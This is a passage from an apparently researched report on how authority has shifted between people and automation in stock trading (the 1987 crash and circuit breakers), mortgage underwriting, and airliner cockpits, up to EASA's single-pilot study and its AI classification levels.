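Each 10% fall makes the fund sell about 22% of the stock it still has, which is close to real practice. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which investigated the crash under the banker Nicholas Brady, found that a fund following a typical model would sell more than 20% of its portfolio after a 10% fall. Selling leaves this fund with $86.9 million instead of $83.7 million, but only if somebody will buy at those prices.

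If many funds follow the same rule, their sales lower prices, which leads to more sales. Suppose insured funds hold $60 billion of stock and sell 2% of it, or $1.2 billion, for every 1% fall in prices. Suppose every $1 billion of sales lowers prices by another 0.5% (an invented figure). Bad news that lowers prices by 3% then causes $3.6 billion of sales, which lower prices by another 1.8%, which causes another $2.16 billion of sales, and so on. Each round is 0.6 times the size of the one before, so the total fall is 3% ÷ (1 − 0.6), or 7.5%.

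With $15 billion insured, each round would be 0.15 times the size of the last, and the same news would lower prices by about 3.5%. With $100 billion insured, each round would be as large as the one before, and prices would keep falling until new buyers appeared or trading stopped. Brady's task force put the actual amount at $60 billion to $90 billion in October 1987, after it more than quadrupled during the year.

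People still had authority over these trades. Carlson notes that the firms selling portfolio insurance ran their models only from time to time and then traded in batches, and that clients could depart from the advice. But reviewing the orders one at a time would not have helped much. A person checking one fund's order against its model would have found nothing wrong, because the danger came from how many other funds were about to place the same order.

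### The crash of October 19, 1987

The fall began on Wednesday, October 14, with news of a larger trade deficit than investors expected and a bill to remove tax benefits for corporate takeovers. By the end of Friday the market was down about 10%. Brady's task force calculated that the insurers' models already required at least $12 billion of sales, but the insurers had made less than $4 billion of them. Over the weekend, one adviser told a client to sell 70% of its remaining stock on Monday. Other traders could foresee these sales, so some sold first, hoping to buy back at lower prices.

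On Monday morning, sell orders were so heavy that many specialists did not open trading in their stocks for up to an hour. The published indexes kept using Friday's closing prices for those stocks, which made futures look extraordinarily cheap compared with stocks. Index arbitrage had worked well in normal markets, but arbitrageurs were now relying on out-of-date prices. They sent in orders to sell stocks at whatever price they could get, and when the stocks opened, they found that they had sold for much less than they expected. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's *Final Report* (1988) on the crash found similar distortions later that day and the next, caused by trading delays, late reports and some specialists' efforts to smooth out price gaps.

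The Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 508 points that day, or 22.6%. On the worst day of the 1929 crash, it had fallen 12.8%. From Tuesday's close to the following Monday's, the Dow lost 31% and US stocks lost about $1 trillion in value, though only 3% of all shares changed hands.

DOT could not keep up with Monday's orders, and after about 2 p.m. many arbitrageurs stopped using it. On Tuesday the NYSE barred brokers from using it for index arbitrage on their own accounts. The ban protected the stock market from one source of selling but kept out arbitrageurs who would normally have bought futures. S&P 500 futures fell 27% between 10 a.m. and 12:15 p.m., and the task force thought the loss of their buying had contributed greatly to the drop.

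At 12:15 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange suspended futures trading, and the Dow rose 125 points in the next 45 minutes. When futures trading resumed, the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. The timing suggests that the futures market was pushing stock prices down, but this was a single episode, on a day when companies were also announcing plans to buy their own shares and rumors were spreading about which exchanges might close or fail.

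### How much of the fall was due to automated selling?

On October 19, portfolio insurers sold futures equivalent to about $4 billion of stock, more than 40% of futures volume excluding floor traders' own dealings. In the stock market, three insurers sold just under $2 billion, or about 9% of the total. Together, these sales made up roughly 15% of the $41 billion traded in the two markets.

Brady's task force gave the insurers a larger role than 15% might suggest, because they sold regardless of price and the prospect of more such selling led others to sell too. The task force also noted that even on Monday the insurers sold only a small fraction of what their formulas called for.

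Other investigators disagreed, as Carlson recounts. The SEC thought that portfolio insurance concentrated and sped up selling, and scared off buyers who could not tell how much more was coming. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's committee accepted that it had contributed significantly to selling in futures but thought it could not alone explain the size of the crash. Kalo Hineman, acting chairman of the agency that regulates futures, said that the trading records did not fit the theory of a downward spiral between insurers and arbitrageurs. Each organization had an interest in the answer, since the insurers did most of their trading in the market the Chicago exchange ran and Hineman's agency regulated.

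The timing abroad supports the doubters to some extent. London was already down 10% by midday on Monday, before New York opened, although some of the selling there came from American mutual funds trying to sell before others did. When the economist Robert Shiller surveyed investors soon after the crash, many said they had reacted more to the price movements than to any particular news, and people who sell because prices are falling create the same feedback as a formula does.

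Portfolio insurance probably made a large fall considerably larger. We can't work out how much larger from portfolio insurers' share of sales, because the effect depends on how other traders would have acted without them.

### Circuit breakers and the curb on index arbitrage

The task force recommended circuit breakers, which limit or halt trading when prices move too far. In October 1988 the SEC approved halting all US stock markets for one hour if the Dow fell 250 points in a day, and for two hours if it fell 400. A halt stops human traders as well as machines. It is meant to give people time to find out what is happening and to attract buyers, so in effect it gives people more capacity to review trades by stopping new ones.

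The NYSE also restricted automated trading directly, through Rule 80A. The first version, from April 1988, limited the use of the exchange's order systems after the Dow moved 50 points. After another plunge on October 13, 1989, the exchange responded to public anger by proposing a stricter version. WatersTechnology's *Proposed Curbs On Programs Meet Opposition* reported that most of the comment letters opposed it. From 1990, once the Dow fell 50 points, index arbitrageurs could no longer sell a stock at a price that pushed it lower. A similar limit applied to buying when the market rose. A separate provision, the "sidecar", delayed program trades for five minutes if S&P 500 futures fell 12 points.

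Because the triggers were fixed numbers of points, the rules became stricter as the stock market rose, without anyone deciding that they should. The circuit breakers first stopped trading on October 27, 1997. By then the first trigger, 350 points, was a fall of only 4.5%. Trading stopped at 2:36 p.m. for half an hour, according to the SEC's *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998). When it resumed, the Dow fell to the second trigger and ended the day down 7.2%. The SEC later testified that the markets had been working efficiently when the halt began and were in no danger of breaking down. In 1998 it replaced the point triggers with falls of 10%, 20% and 30%.

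The same thing happened to Rule 80A, whose 50-point trigger was about 0.65% of the Dow in October 1997. The curb took effect 9 times in 1993 and 366 times in 1998, or more than once per trading day. The SEC's *Order Approving Proposed Rule Change by the New York Stock Exchange* (1999) let the exchange raise the trigger to 2%, a level that would have been reached 42 times in 1998. It also let the exchange drop the sidecar, which had made no visible difference in the 1997 fall. The SEC doubted the rest of the rule too, arguing that index arbitrage keeps stock and futures prices in line and that restricting it could disconnect the two markets, as had happened in 1987.

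The NYSE abolished the curb in October 2007. In its filing, which appears in the SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2007), the exchange argued that the curb did not affect volatility and covered only one of the many trading strategies then in use.

The retreat from automated trading was limited and temporary, though it lasted 19 years. Rule 80A slowed one strategy on volatile days but did not return any decisions to people. Meanwhile, the floor became more automated. Within 18 months of the crash, specialists had moved all their order books from paper to computers. By about 1999, SuperDOT handled 90% of the exchange's volume, and the exchange could process five times the volume of October 1987.

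The market-wide halts remained in place after the flash crash of 2010. The SEC made them permanent in 2022, even though its *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022) called the evidence that they calm markets "not conclusive". Keeping a halt available takes little work while markets are calm, because nobody has to keep checking trades.

### From knockout rules to default models

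Until about 1990, people called underwriters decided whether a borrower qualified for a mortgage. They applied "knockout rules", such as a maximum ratio of the loan to the value of the house and a maximum ratio of monthly payments to income. In the early 1990s, several lenders tried to program rules like these. *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015* (Foote, Loewenstein and Willen, 2019) explains why this was harder than it looked. Applications that passed every rule were easy to decide, but when one failed a rule, underwriters judged whether, say, a good credit history made up for high payments, and they could not spell out how they did it.

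This judgment was not necessarily good either, because mortgage defaults are rare and one underwriter was unlikely to see enough of them to learn how much each risk mattered.

Other companies gave up on imitating underwriters and instead used records of many past loans to estimate which features predicted default. Credit scores, which lenders had long used for other consumer loans, improved the predictions a lot. The ratio of payments to income added little. Foote and colleagues find the result for the ratio plausible, because people usually default after their income drops, and their income when they took out the loan does little to predict a later drop.

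The most important of these systems came from Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae, two companies chartered by Congress that buy mortgages from lenders. Freddie Mac introduced Loan Prospector in 1995, and Fannie Mae followed soon afterward with Desktop Underwriter. Each system approved files with a low enough predicted risk of default and referred riskier ones to a human underwriter, who could still approve them. Even when the system approved a file, people still had to check facts such as the borrower's income and the value of the house.

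Foote and colleagues quote an early example from two supporters of the technology. Louise Beyler of Gainesville, Georgia, was self-employed, earned $19,000 a year and wanted to buy a house for $105,500. The payments would take nearly 45% of her income. Many lenders would have turned her down, but an automated system helped her get approval in three days.

By 2002 lenders made about two-thirds of US home mortgages through Loan Prospector, Desktop Underwriter or their own systems, according to Credit Slips' *Automated Underwriting* (2006). Savings help explain why these systems spread so quickly. Inman News' *Lenders reap tech paybacks* (2002) describes a Fannie Mae study in which lenders that dealt directly with borrowers saved about $1,300 per loan by using automated underwriting from the start of an application. Fannie Mae was promoting its own product, and the figure probably includes more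 than the cost of human judgment. But if a full manual review did cost $1,300 and a default cost $30,000, the review would have to lower the chance of default by more than 4 percentage points to be worthwhile. Few applications can have carried that much avoidable risk in the 1990s, when defaults were rare.

The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Credit Scoring Overview* (2003) mentions concerns that credit scoring might harm groups that lenders had historically underserved. A 2002 study by Gates, Perry and Zorn, subtitled "Good News for the Underserved", compared Freddie Mac's system with traditional underwriting. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Study Finds Freddie Mac's Automated Underwriting Less Biased Against Minority, Low-Income Applicants* reported the study's conclusion that the system predicted default better and discriminated less. According to the article, the study was probably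 the first published work to give the demographics of borrowers whose loans went through such a system.

The result fits what Foote and colleagues say, that an underwriter could build up little experience of default. But Gates and Zorn are also among the Freddie Mac staff who wrote a follow-up paper, Gates, Waldron and Zorn (2003), in *Automated Underwriting*, so the company was in effect assessing its own product. Default records exist only for loans that were made, so they can't show how well either method judged the people it turned away. The study also predates the fall in house prices, so it could not test how the system would perform when prices fell.

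### The mortgage crisis as a context change

A borrower who loses a job while house prices are rising can usually sell the house and repay the loan. If the house is worth less than the borrower owes, selling it won't cover the debt, and default becomes much more likely. When US house prices fell across the country from about 2006, borrowers with the same credit score and down payment were therefore more likely to default than before. Models fitted to data from the preceding years had few examples of such conditions.

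American Banker's *Mortgage Industry's Need for Speed Played Big Role in Crisis*, an opinion piece, criticizes automated underwriting for replacing human controls that had worked for decades with models only as good as the last several years of data. It also blames automation for the spread of loans with little documentation. Lenders at first skipped some checks on income, assets and employment only when refinancing loans for borrowers whose payment record they knew, but later skipped them much more widely.

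Automation also reached subprime lending, or loans to borrowers with poor credit. A former lender recalls in HousingWire that most subprime lenders had some automated system by 2004, and that the best systems could decide on their own when to make an exception to the guidelines. An approval nearly guaranteed the loan if somebody could verify the application's information and the property's value.

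Foote and colleagues argue that the technology did not start the boom. If new lending rules had driven it, they reason, people with low incomes should have been able to borrow more relative to others. This happened in the 1990s, when lenders adopted the default models and relaxed their limits on payments relative to income. Homeownership rose especially among young college graduates, whose incomes were low but likely to grow. But in the 2000s, the average new mortgage grew at about the same rate at all income levels. They think this happened because people widely expected house prices to keep rising, so borrowers at every income level wanted larger loans and lenders were willing to make them.

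The economists Atif Mian and Amir Sufi had instead found in 2009 that total mortgage lending grew fastest in low-income zip codes, and blamed looser income requirements. Adelino, Schoar and Severino later separated the number of loans from their size, and found that only the number had grown faster in low-income areas than elsewhere. Mian and Sufi replied in 2017 that this analysis mishandled second mortgages and relied on incomes that borrowers or brokers had overstated. Foote and colleagues corrected for both problems and still found that loan sizes had grown evenly.

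This is fairly good evidence about what started the boom, but it doesn't rule out a role for the technology. In an earlier version of the paper, Foote, Loewenstein and Willen (2018) accept that automated underwriting may have let the boom grow by making it easier for borrowers and lenders to act on their optimism. The dispute is also about who borrowed how much, not whether human underwriters would have turned down the loans that failed. They might have approved them, because optimism about house prices affects people too, and human underwriters had no more experience of a nationwide fall than the models had data on one.

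The dispute over overstated incomes suggests that the worst failure was in checking the facts on loan applications. In five states, including California and New York, the average income on mortgage records in 2005 and 2006 was up to 30% higher than in census surveys of similar homeowners. In 2000 the gap had been no more than 10%. Some of the increase may be innocent, since borrowers have to document more of their income to qualify for larger loans, but some of it was probably fraud. A model can't reliably predict whether a borrower will default if the income entered is invented. Checking such facts was the main task left to people after lenders handed the judgment of risk to machines, and many lenders stopped doing much of it.

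The models may even have encouraged lenders to stop verifying income, since paying somebody to check it seems pointless if it adds little to a prediction of default. But most of the loans in the historical data came from lenders who did verify income and who turned away applicants with very high payments, so the data can't show what happens when lenders stop doing both.

Lenders loosened the rules around automated underwriting, and that probably did more damage than the models' own errors. But the models were also untested in a nationwide fall in house prices, and because automated approval was cheap, lenders quickly approved large numbers of loans based on bad information.

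### Which checks came back

After the crisis, lenders tightened their standards, partly because of new regulation. MBA NewsLink's *A Bright, Predictable Line Between Underwriting, Credit Availability* reports that loan quality improved dramatically but that many arguably creditworthy people could no longer borrow.

Verification was the main check to return. Since January 2014, federal rules have required mortgage lenders to make a good-faith judgment that the borrower can repay, and to verify income or assets from reliable records such as tax returns or payroll statements. A limit on debt, an old knockout rule, also returned. To get the strongest legal protection, a lender generally had to keep the borrower's total debt payments to 43% of income or less. But regulators exempted loans that Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac could buy from this limit, and those companies still relied on their automated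 systems to judge risk. A loan like Louise Beyler's would probably have exceeded the limit but could still have qualified under the exemption. Regulators later replaced the 43% limit with a test based on the loan's price.

Lenders therefore brought people back to check the facts, while machines continued to do most of the risk assessment. The crisis also produced data the machines had lacked, records of how mortgages performed under severe stress. *Underwriting Standards, Loan Products and Performance* used these records and found that a traditional automated system could use them to lend responsibly to some of the borrowers whom the tighter standards had shut out.

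## Accidents test the two-pilot cockpit, 1994–2026

The dispute over the flight engineer was about whether two pilots could manage the work. Several of the best-known airliner accidents since then involved pilots and automation working against each other, or automation shutting off and leaving the pilots to cope. The 1981 task force had little evidence on these problems. Regulators and manufacturers responded to the accidents by changing who or what had final authority, sometimes in favor of people and sometimes in favor of machines.

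### Nagoya, 1994: pilots against the autopilot

On April 26, 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300 was approaching Nagoya, Japan, with the first officer flying by hand. According to the 1996 report of Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, he accidentally triggered the go-around lever, which makes the aircraft abandon the landing and climb. The crew then engaged the autopilot while the aircraft was still in go-around mode, and the first officer pushed the control column forward to descend back to the landing path.

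A push that hard would have disconnected the autopilot on many aircraft, but not on this one in this mode. The first officer's push moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the back of the tail, to lower the nose. The autopilot was still set to climb, so it tilted the whole horizontal tail the other way, almost as far as it would go. When the captain took over and tried to climb away, the nose rose steeply and the aircraft stalled. The crash killed 264 of the 271 people on board.

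Pilots had fought the autopilot in this way before. In 1993 Airbus had offered airlines a modification that disconnected the autopilot if a pilot pushed hard enough on the controls, but it was optional and China Airlines had not yet installed it. After the crash, regulators made it compulsory. This shifted authority to the pilot, even though a pilot had made the first mistake at Nagoya. Either the pilot or the autopilot could have flown the aircraft safely alone, so the urgent task was to ensure that only one of them had control when they conflicted.

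### Überlingen, 2002: a controller against a computer

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system, TCAS, that tracks nearby aircraft by radio. If two equipped aircraft get too close, their computers coordinate so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter were converging near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The Swiss controller was working alone and noticed the conflict late. He told the Tupolev's pilots to descend. Seven seconds later, their collision-avoidance system (TCAS) issued an instruction to climb, while the 757's issued one to descend. The 757's pilots followed TCAS and the Tupolev's pilots followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. They collided about half a minute later, killing all 71 people on board.

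Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reported in 2004 that the international and national rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operating manual treated air traffic control as the most important safeguard. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, made explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if a controller says the opposite, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Controllers must stop giving conflicting instructions once a pilot reports a TCAS instruction.

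Here authority moved to the machine, partly because TCAS had fresher data than the controller's radar. A simpler reason was that the two aircraft's computers choose opposite directions, which protects them only if both crews obey. A later version of the software added some protection by reversing one aircraft's instruction when the other isn't following its own. On most aircraft the machine chooses the maneuver and the pilots still fly it by hand, though some newer Airbus autopilots can fly it automatically.

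### Air France 447, 2009: automation hands back control

On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet between Rio de Janeiro and Paris when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. Without reliable speeds the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode that lacked their usual protection against stalling. The captain had left a few minutes earlier to rest, so two copilots were in the cockpit.

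According to the 2012 report of the French investigation bureau, the BEA, the copilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the aircraft had climbed to nearly 38,000 feet and stalled. The speed readings were wrong for less than a minute. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never recognized the stall. The warning then stopped because the measured speed was so low that the computers rejected it as invalid. When the copilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed became valid again and the warning resumed. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and could not work out what was happening either. All 228 people on board died.

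The BEA listed "the absence of any training, at high altitude, in manual aeroplane handling" among the contributing causes. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* cites this passage as an example of Bainbridge's ironies. European regulators had most of the probes replaced, and both the United States and Europe later required airlines to train pilots in recovering from stalls. The division of work hardly changed, since an autopilot that loses its speed data will still hand the aircraft to the pilots, who should now be better prepared.

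### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–2019: one faulty sensor

Boeing gave the 737 MAX a function called MCAS, which tilts the horizontal tail to lower the nose when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft has two sensors that measure this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time.

On October 29, 2018, one of the sensors on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. According to the 2019 report by Indonesia's transport safety committee, MCAS repeatedly lowered the nose, and the captain countered it more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer, who did not counter it enough. The crash killed 189 people. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and respond within seconds, but it had not described MCAS in their manuals. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column stopped the automatic system from lowering the nose further, but Boeing had designed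 MCAS to bypass that cutoff. As a result, much as at Nagoya, the crew struggled against an automatic system that was moving the tail against them.

Another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before and landed safely after switching off the motor that moves the tail. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat reportedly helped them.

On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing 157. By then, pilots had instructions to switch the motor off. The crew did so, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the tail back by hand. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS lowered the nose again. Ethiopia's investigators blamed MCAS in their final report. The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed about MCAS but objected that the investigators had given too little attention to the crew's performance, including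 their failure to reduce thrust.

Regulators grounded the aircraft, and the FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and switches itself off if they disagree, leaving the pilots to fly without it, as the Trident's duplex landing system did. It still acts without a command from the pilots, but only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and never so strongly that a pilot can't overcome it by pulling on the column. Pilots must also practice the failure in a simulator.

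### How well pilots fly without automation

In each of these accidents, the pilots had only seconds or minutes to understand an unusual situation. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested how well ordinary airline pilots manage without automation. The researchers put 16 active Boeing 747-400 pilots, averaging 17,844 flight hours, in a NASA simulator. The pilots flew on autopilot, then by hand with a flight director (a display that shows which control inputs to make), then by hand with only basic instruments. In another part of the test, they had to navigate without the flight management computer.

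| Task | Significant errors |
|---|---|
| Keeping to an assigned speed on arrival, on autopilot | 4 of 48 |
| The same, by hand with a flight director | 11 of 48 |
| The same, by hand with basic instruments | 7 of 48 |
| Setting the final approach course without the computer | 4 of 16 |
| Identifying the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Staying above the minimum altitude on approach | 3 of 16 |
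| Flying the published heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 |

The differences between the first three rows are not statistically significant. The pilots' basic control of the aircraft had held up fairly well, but their ability to keep track of where it was and what came next had not. Only one of the 16 pilots completed the navigation test without any of the errors the researchers counted.

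The researchers also disabled the warnings that normally identify a faulty instrument, then made instruments fail. When the altimeter was wrong, 12 of the 16 pilots followed it away from their assigned altitude, including all five who did not check the other altimeters. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 flew on until the stall warning went off. Most then lowered the nose, which the Air France copilot had mostly failed to do, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots set off the warning between 4 and 13 times.

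About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time on autopilot and 7% of the time when flying by hand with basic instruments. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their skills only if they follow along while the computer navigates. That is plausible, but the study tested 16 people once, and some pilots may just be less attentive, with or without automation.

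Nobody had measured how well these pilots flew earlier in their careers, so the study can't show directly that they got worse. It probably also exaggerates how often such errors would go uncorrected, because the copilot was working for the researchers and had orders not to point anything out.

Other studies found more trouble with basic control. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, had 30 airline pilots fly five basic maneuvers without automation, and their performance fell below the standard for a US airline pilot's license. Haslbeck and Hörmann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, had 126 randomly selected pilots fly a landing approach by hand. They grouped the pilots by rank (captain or first officer) and by whether they flew short-haul or long-haul, where pilots make only a few flights a month. Recent practice predicted precise control significantly better than total flight experience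 did. These findings need not contradict those of Casner and colleagues, who counted only deviations of more than 10 knots or 300 feet and would have missed smaller losses of precision.

In January 2013 the FAA issued a safety alert that encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often when conditions allow. The agency had found an increase in handling errors, and it warned that constant use of automation could weaken a pilot's ability to recover the aircraft quickly. The FAA issued another alert in 2017 and broader guidance in 2022, but airlines can decide how far to follow any of this advice.

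The advice may also focus on the wrong skills. Of the 16 pilots in the 747 study, 11 at least sometimes switched off the autopilot for practice, but only two also switched off the flight director, and none practiced navigating without the computer. They got the most practice at hand flying, the skill people forget most slowly. The pilots had also learned to fly by hand before they had much automation, and Casner and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to pilots who never mastered hand flying.

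Massy-Beresford and Broderick's *ICAO Study* reports that an ICAO working group found many pilots still rely too much on automation. One reason may be that airlines record flight data and flag deviations. According to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), pilots avoid flying by hand on real flights because they don't want to trigger those alerts. An airline that encourages manual practice but investigates every deviation gives its pilots a good reason to leave the autopilot on.

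### The plan for one pilot in cruise

A long flight needs more than two pilots, because they take turns resting. Most countries require three pilots for flights of 8 to 12 hours and four for longer ones, according to Diario Libre's *El empuje por automatizar los aviones para eliminar las posiciones de pilotos* (2026). If one pilot could fly alone in cruise while the other slept, some of those flights could operate with two.

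According to Forbes' *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*, the manufacturers Airbus and Dassault asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in 2017 to look into flying with one pilot at the controls. Airbus expected the technology to be ready on some aircraft by 2025 and worked with Cathay Pacific to introduce it on long-haul flights. Lufthansa ran trials but had no plans to adopt it. Airbus has also flown an A350 that taxied, took off and landed by itself while the pilots held their hands over the controls (pictured in FLYER), so routine flying is not the main obstacle.

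Diario Libre estimates that long-haul airlines such as Iberia or United might save 2–3% of their operating costs. That seems about right, since pilots account for up to 10% of those costs and the plan would remove roughly one in three pilots on many long flights. But the savings depend on regulators letting two pilots work longer shifts. In a study for EASA, *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) saw no sign that duty limits would change, so they expected no such savings.

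#### The simulator trial

*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes a trial that was part of the study. In September 2024, nine crews each flew two scenarios in an A350 simulator in Munich. The captain left the cockpit to "rest", and then either a passenger became seriously ill or two hydraulic systems failed one after the other. The first officer had to decide when to call the captain, who came back after about two minutes. To allow for grogginess after sleep, the captain was not supposed to take part in decisions for 15 minutes.

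In 8 of the 18 runs, the first officer diverted to another airport without waiting for the captain. Four of these crews changed the airport once the captain was back on duty. Other first officers waited, and one kept flying toward Iceland with failed hydraulics, away from airports in the British Isles. Captains told the researchers that they would always want a say in a decision to divert because they are responsible for the flight. In 11 of the 18 runs, the captain did not follow the 15-minute rule.

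In the hydraulic scenario, three of the nine first officers rated their mental workload between 8 and 10 out of 10, while another rated it close to zero. One first officer accidentally switched off the autopilot just after the first failure and noticed only because of a second warning. Several pilots said the same failure would have been much harder on an older aircraft.

Nobody had actually slept, and everyone knew that something would go wrong. The trial also had no runs in which both pilots stayed in the cockpit, so we can't tell how many of these problems a normal crew would have had. The researchers present the trial as a way to find hazards, not to measure how common they are.

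#### EASA's conclusion

In the final report, Rutten, Zon and Roelen concluded that the study could not demonstrate safety equivalent to that of two pilots. Their main reasons were these:

- **Incapacitation.** In one simulation study, a fellow pilot took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was incapacitated. Existing sensors are slower and less accurate, especially when a pilot is only partly impaired. A computer could watch for odd inputs, but in cruise a pilot may make no inputs for a long time.
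- **Sleep.** A person's thinking may remain impaired for up to 35 minutes after waking, and people are bad at judging this in themselves. A smaller experiment in an A320 simulator found no effect on performance, but it had few participants.
- **Cross-checks.** Software can check some predictable tasks. For the rest, pilots would have to check their own work.
- **Toilet breaks.** Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between breaks on average, while the plan has one pilot alone for up to two and a half.

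The manufacturers had not supplied details of the systems they planned to use, so the study mostly assessed today's cockpits. European rules already allow a shorter version of the arrangement it examined, in which one pilot naps for up to 45 minutes while the other flies.

EASA accepted the conclusion and turned to what it calls the "smart cockpit", systems that reduce workload and monitor the crew's alertness. It wants these systems proven with two pilots on board before it considers anything else. AFM's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025) describes the change as a temporary pause and predicts that Airbus will continue its research.

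Pilots' unions had opposed the plan throughout. The German union Vereinigung Cockpit rejects flying with one pilot in any phase of flight, according to Fliegerweb's *VC lehnt Single Pilot Operations ab*. It also doubts that a second pilot on the ground could help, because it considers the data links too slow and too exposed to hacking. Supporters reply that little happens in cruise and that airlines are short of pilots. EASA's study supports much of what the unions say about safety, though they also have jobs to protect.

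Both supporters and opponents of the two-pilot cockpit can cite fatigue. In a union survey covered in *ECA sieht kaum Fortschritte beim Ermüdungsmanagement der Airlines*, three in four European pilots reported microsleeps in the cockpit. Longer rests might make microsleeps less common, but a microsleep is more dangerous when a pilot is alone in the cockpit.

### Emergency landings without a pilot

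Some small aircraft can already land themselves if the pilot is incapacitated. Garmin's Autoland, introduced in 2019, chooses an airport, flies there, lands and shuts down the engines. A passenger can start it with a button, and it starts by itself if the pilot stops responding or the cabin loses pressure. Regulators first approved it in 2020, and more than 1,700 aircraft now have it, according to King Air Magazine.

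Garmin's Emergency Autoland had its first real use on December 20, 2025, according to AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025). A twin-engine King Air carrying two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet over Colorado. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and Autoland engaged. It announced over the radio that the pilot was incapacitated and landed the aircraft safely near Denver.

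The operator says that neither pilot was incapacitated, and that they chose to leave the system on because they were in cloud and ice over mountains and did not know why cabin pressure had failed. It says they were ready to take over. On this account, which is the operator's and not an investigator's, the pilots kept the authority to decide and used it to let the system land the aircraft.

The flight shows that such a system can work in a real emergency, but one success is little evidence of how often it would fail. The pilots also had to use all of the system or none of it, and it gave air traffic control wrong information about them. An airliner would need a system that could take over only some tasks, because in most emergencies in cruise a pilot can still do part of the job.

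### EASA's classes of AI

EASA is also writing rules for AI in aviation, and it sorts systems by how much they leave to people. The classes in this table come from EASA's March 2024 guidance, except Level 0, which appears in a conference paper by EASA (2026).

| Level | What the AI does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyzes information with no link to a decision | People |
| 1A and 1B | Supplies information (1A) or helps a person choose what to do (1B) | A person, who also carries out every action |
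| 2A and 2B | Cooperates (2A) or collaborates (2B) with a person, and can choose and carry out actions | The person or the AI, but the person can override it |
| 3A | Decides and acts while a person monitors remotely | The AI |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | The AI |

Some Level 2 decisions need a person's approval before they take effect, while others take effect at once but can be reversed by the person. A pilot's job could therefore differ greatly between two systems in the same class. The pilot remains accountable in both cases, but EASA has said it will have to reconsider who is accountable at Level 3.

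In November 2025 EASA proposed its first AI rules, which cover systems that assist people or work with them. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency had not responded to the public comments by September 10, 2026. A second proposal will adapt the rules to particular parts of aviation. Draft guidance that EASA (2026) released in June covers Level 3 for the first time, including operations with no person present.

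Products for airliner cockpits are much less ambitious. FOR-DEC AI, a finalist in a competition that EASA held in September 2026, helps a crew organize information and compare options. Several pilots in the A350 trial had asked for something similar, a second opinion on where to divert. FOR-DEC AI's maker, Kairós Aeroespacial, says that "the pilot remains the decision-maker", which would put it at Level 1. EASA has said that it will at first reject machine learning in the most safety-critical functions.

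The classes apply only to AI, so they would not have covered MCAS, which was conventional software. Yet MCAS acted on its own, and the pilots did not know it existed.

### Why the second pilot is harder to replace

Designers could automate the flight engineer's tasks or move them to the pilots' panels. The second pilot has tasks too, but also notices the other pilot's mistakes and takes over if the other collapses. Two pilots can still do this for each other without a flight engineer, but a pilot flying alone has no one to do it.

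As a rough estimate, suppose that each pilot has a one-in-a-million chance of sudden incapacitation in any hour of flight, and that these events are independent. The chance of losing everyone who can fly is then one in a million million with two pilots and one in a million with one. The single-pilot figure is a thousand times the rate that regulators usually accept for failures that would destroy an airliner. Incapacitation in cruise would rarely cause a crash, because the autopilot would keep flying and the other pilot could wake up. But the incapacitation has to be detected first, and EASA's study found the technology for this inadequate. The assumption of independence is also too generous, since a loss of cabin pressure affects everyone on board.

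Evidence on single-pilot crews is also harder to get than evidence on two-person crews was in 1981. Two-person crews had by then been flying jets for years, and the accident rates in the task force's report imply that they made nearly 16 million departures in the United States in the 1970s. No airline has a comparable record with one pilot in a large jet. Flying has also become much safer, which makes it harder to show that a smaller crew is equally safe. If two-pilot crews had one fatal accident per 5 million flights, single-pilot crews would need to make about 15 million flights without a fatal accident to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher.

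The accidents do not show that a second pilot always helps, since every aircraft had at least two pilots and Air France 447 had three in the cockpit by the end. But accident reports leave out the errors that a colleague caught in time, as they did with the third crew member in 1981. Four crews in the A350 trial changed their diversion airport, a small sample of what those reports miss.

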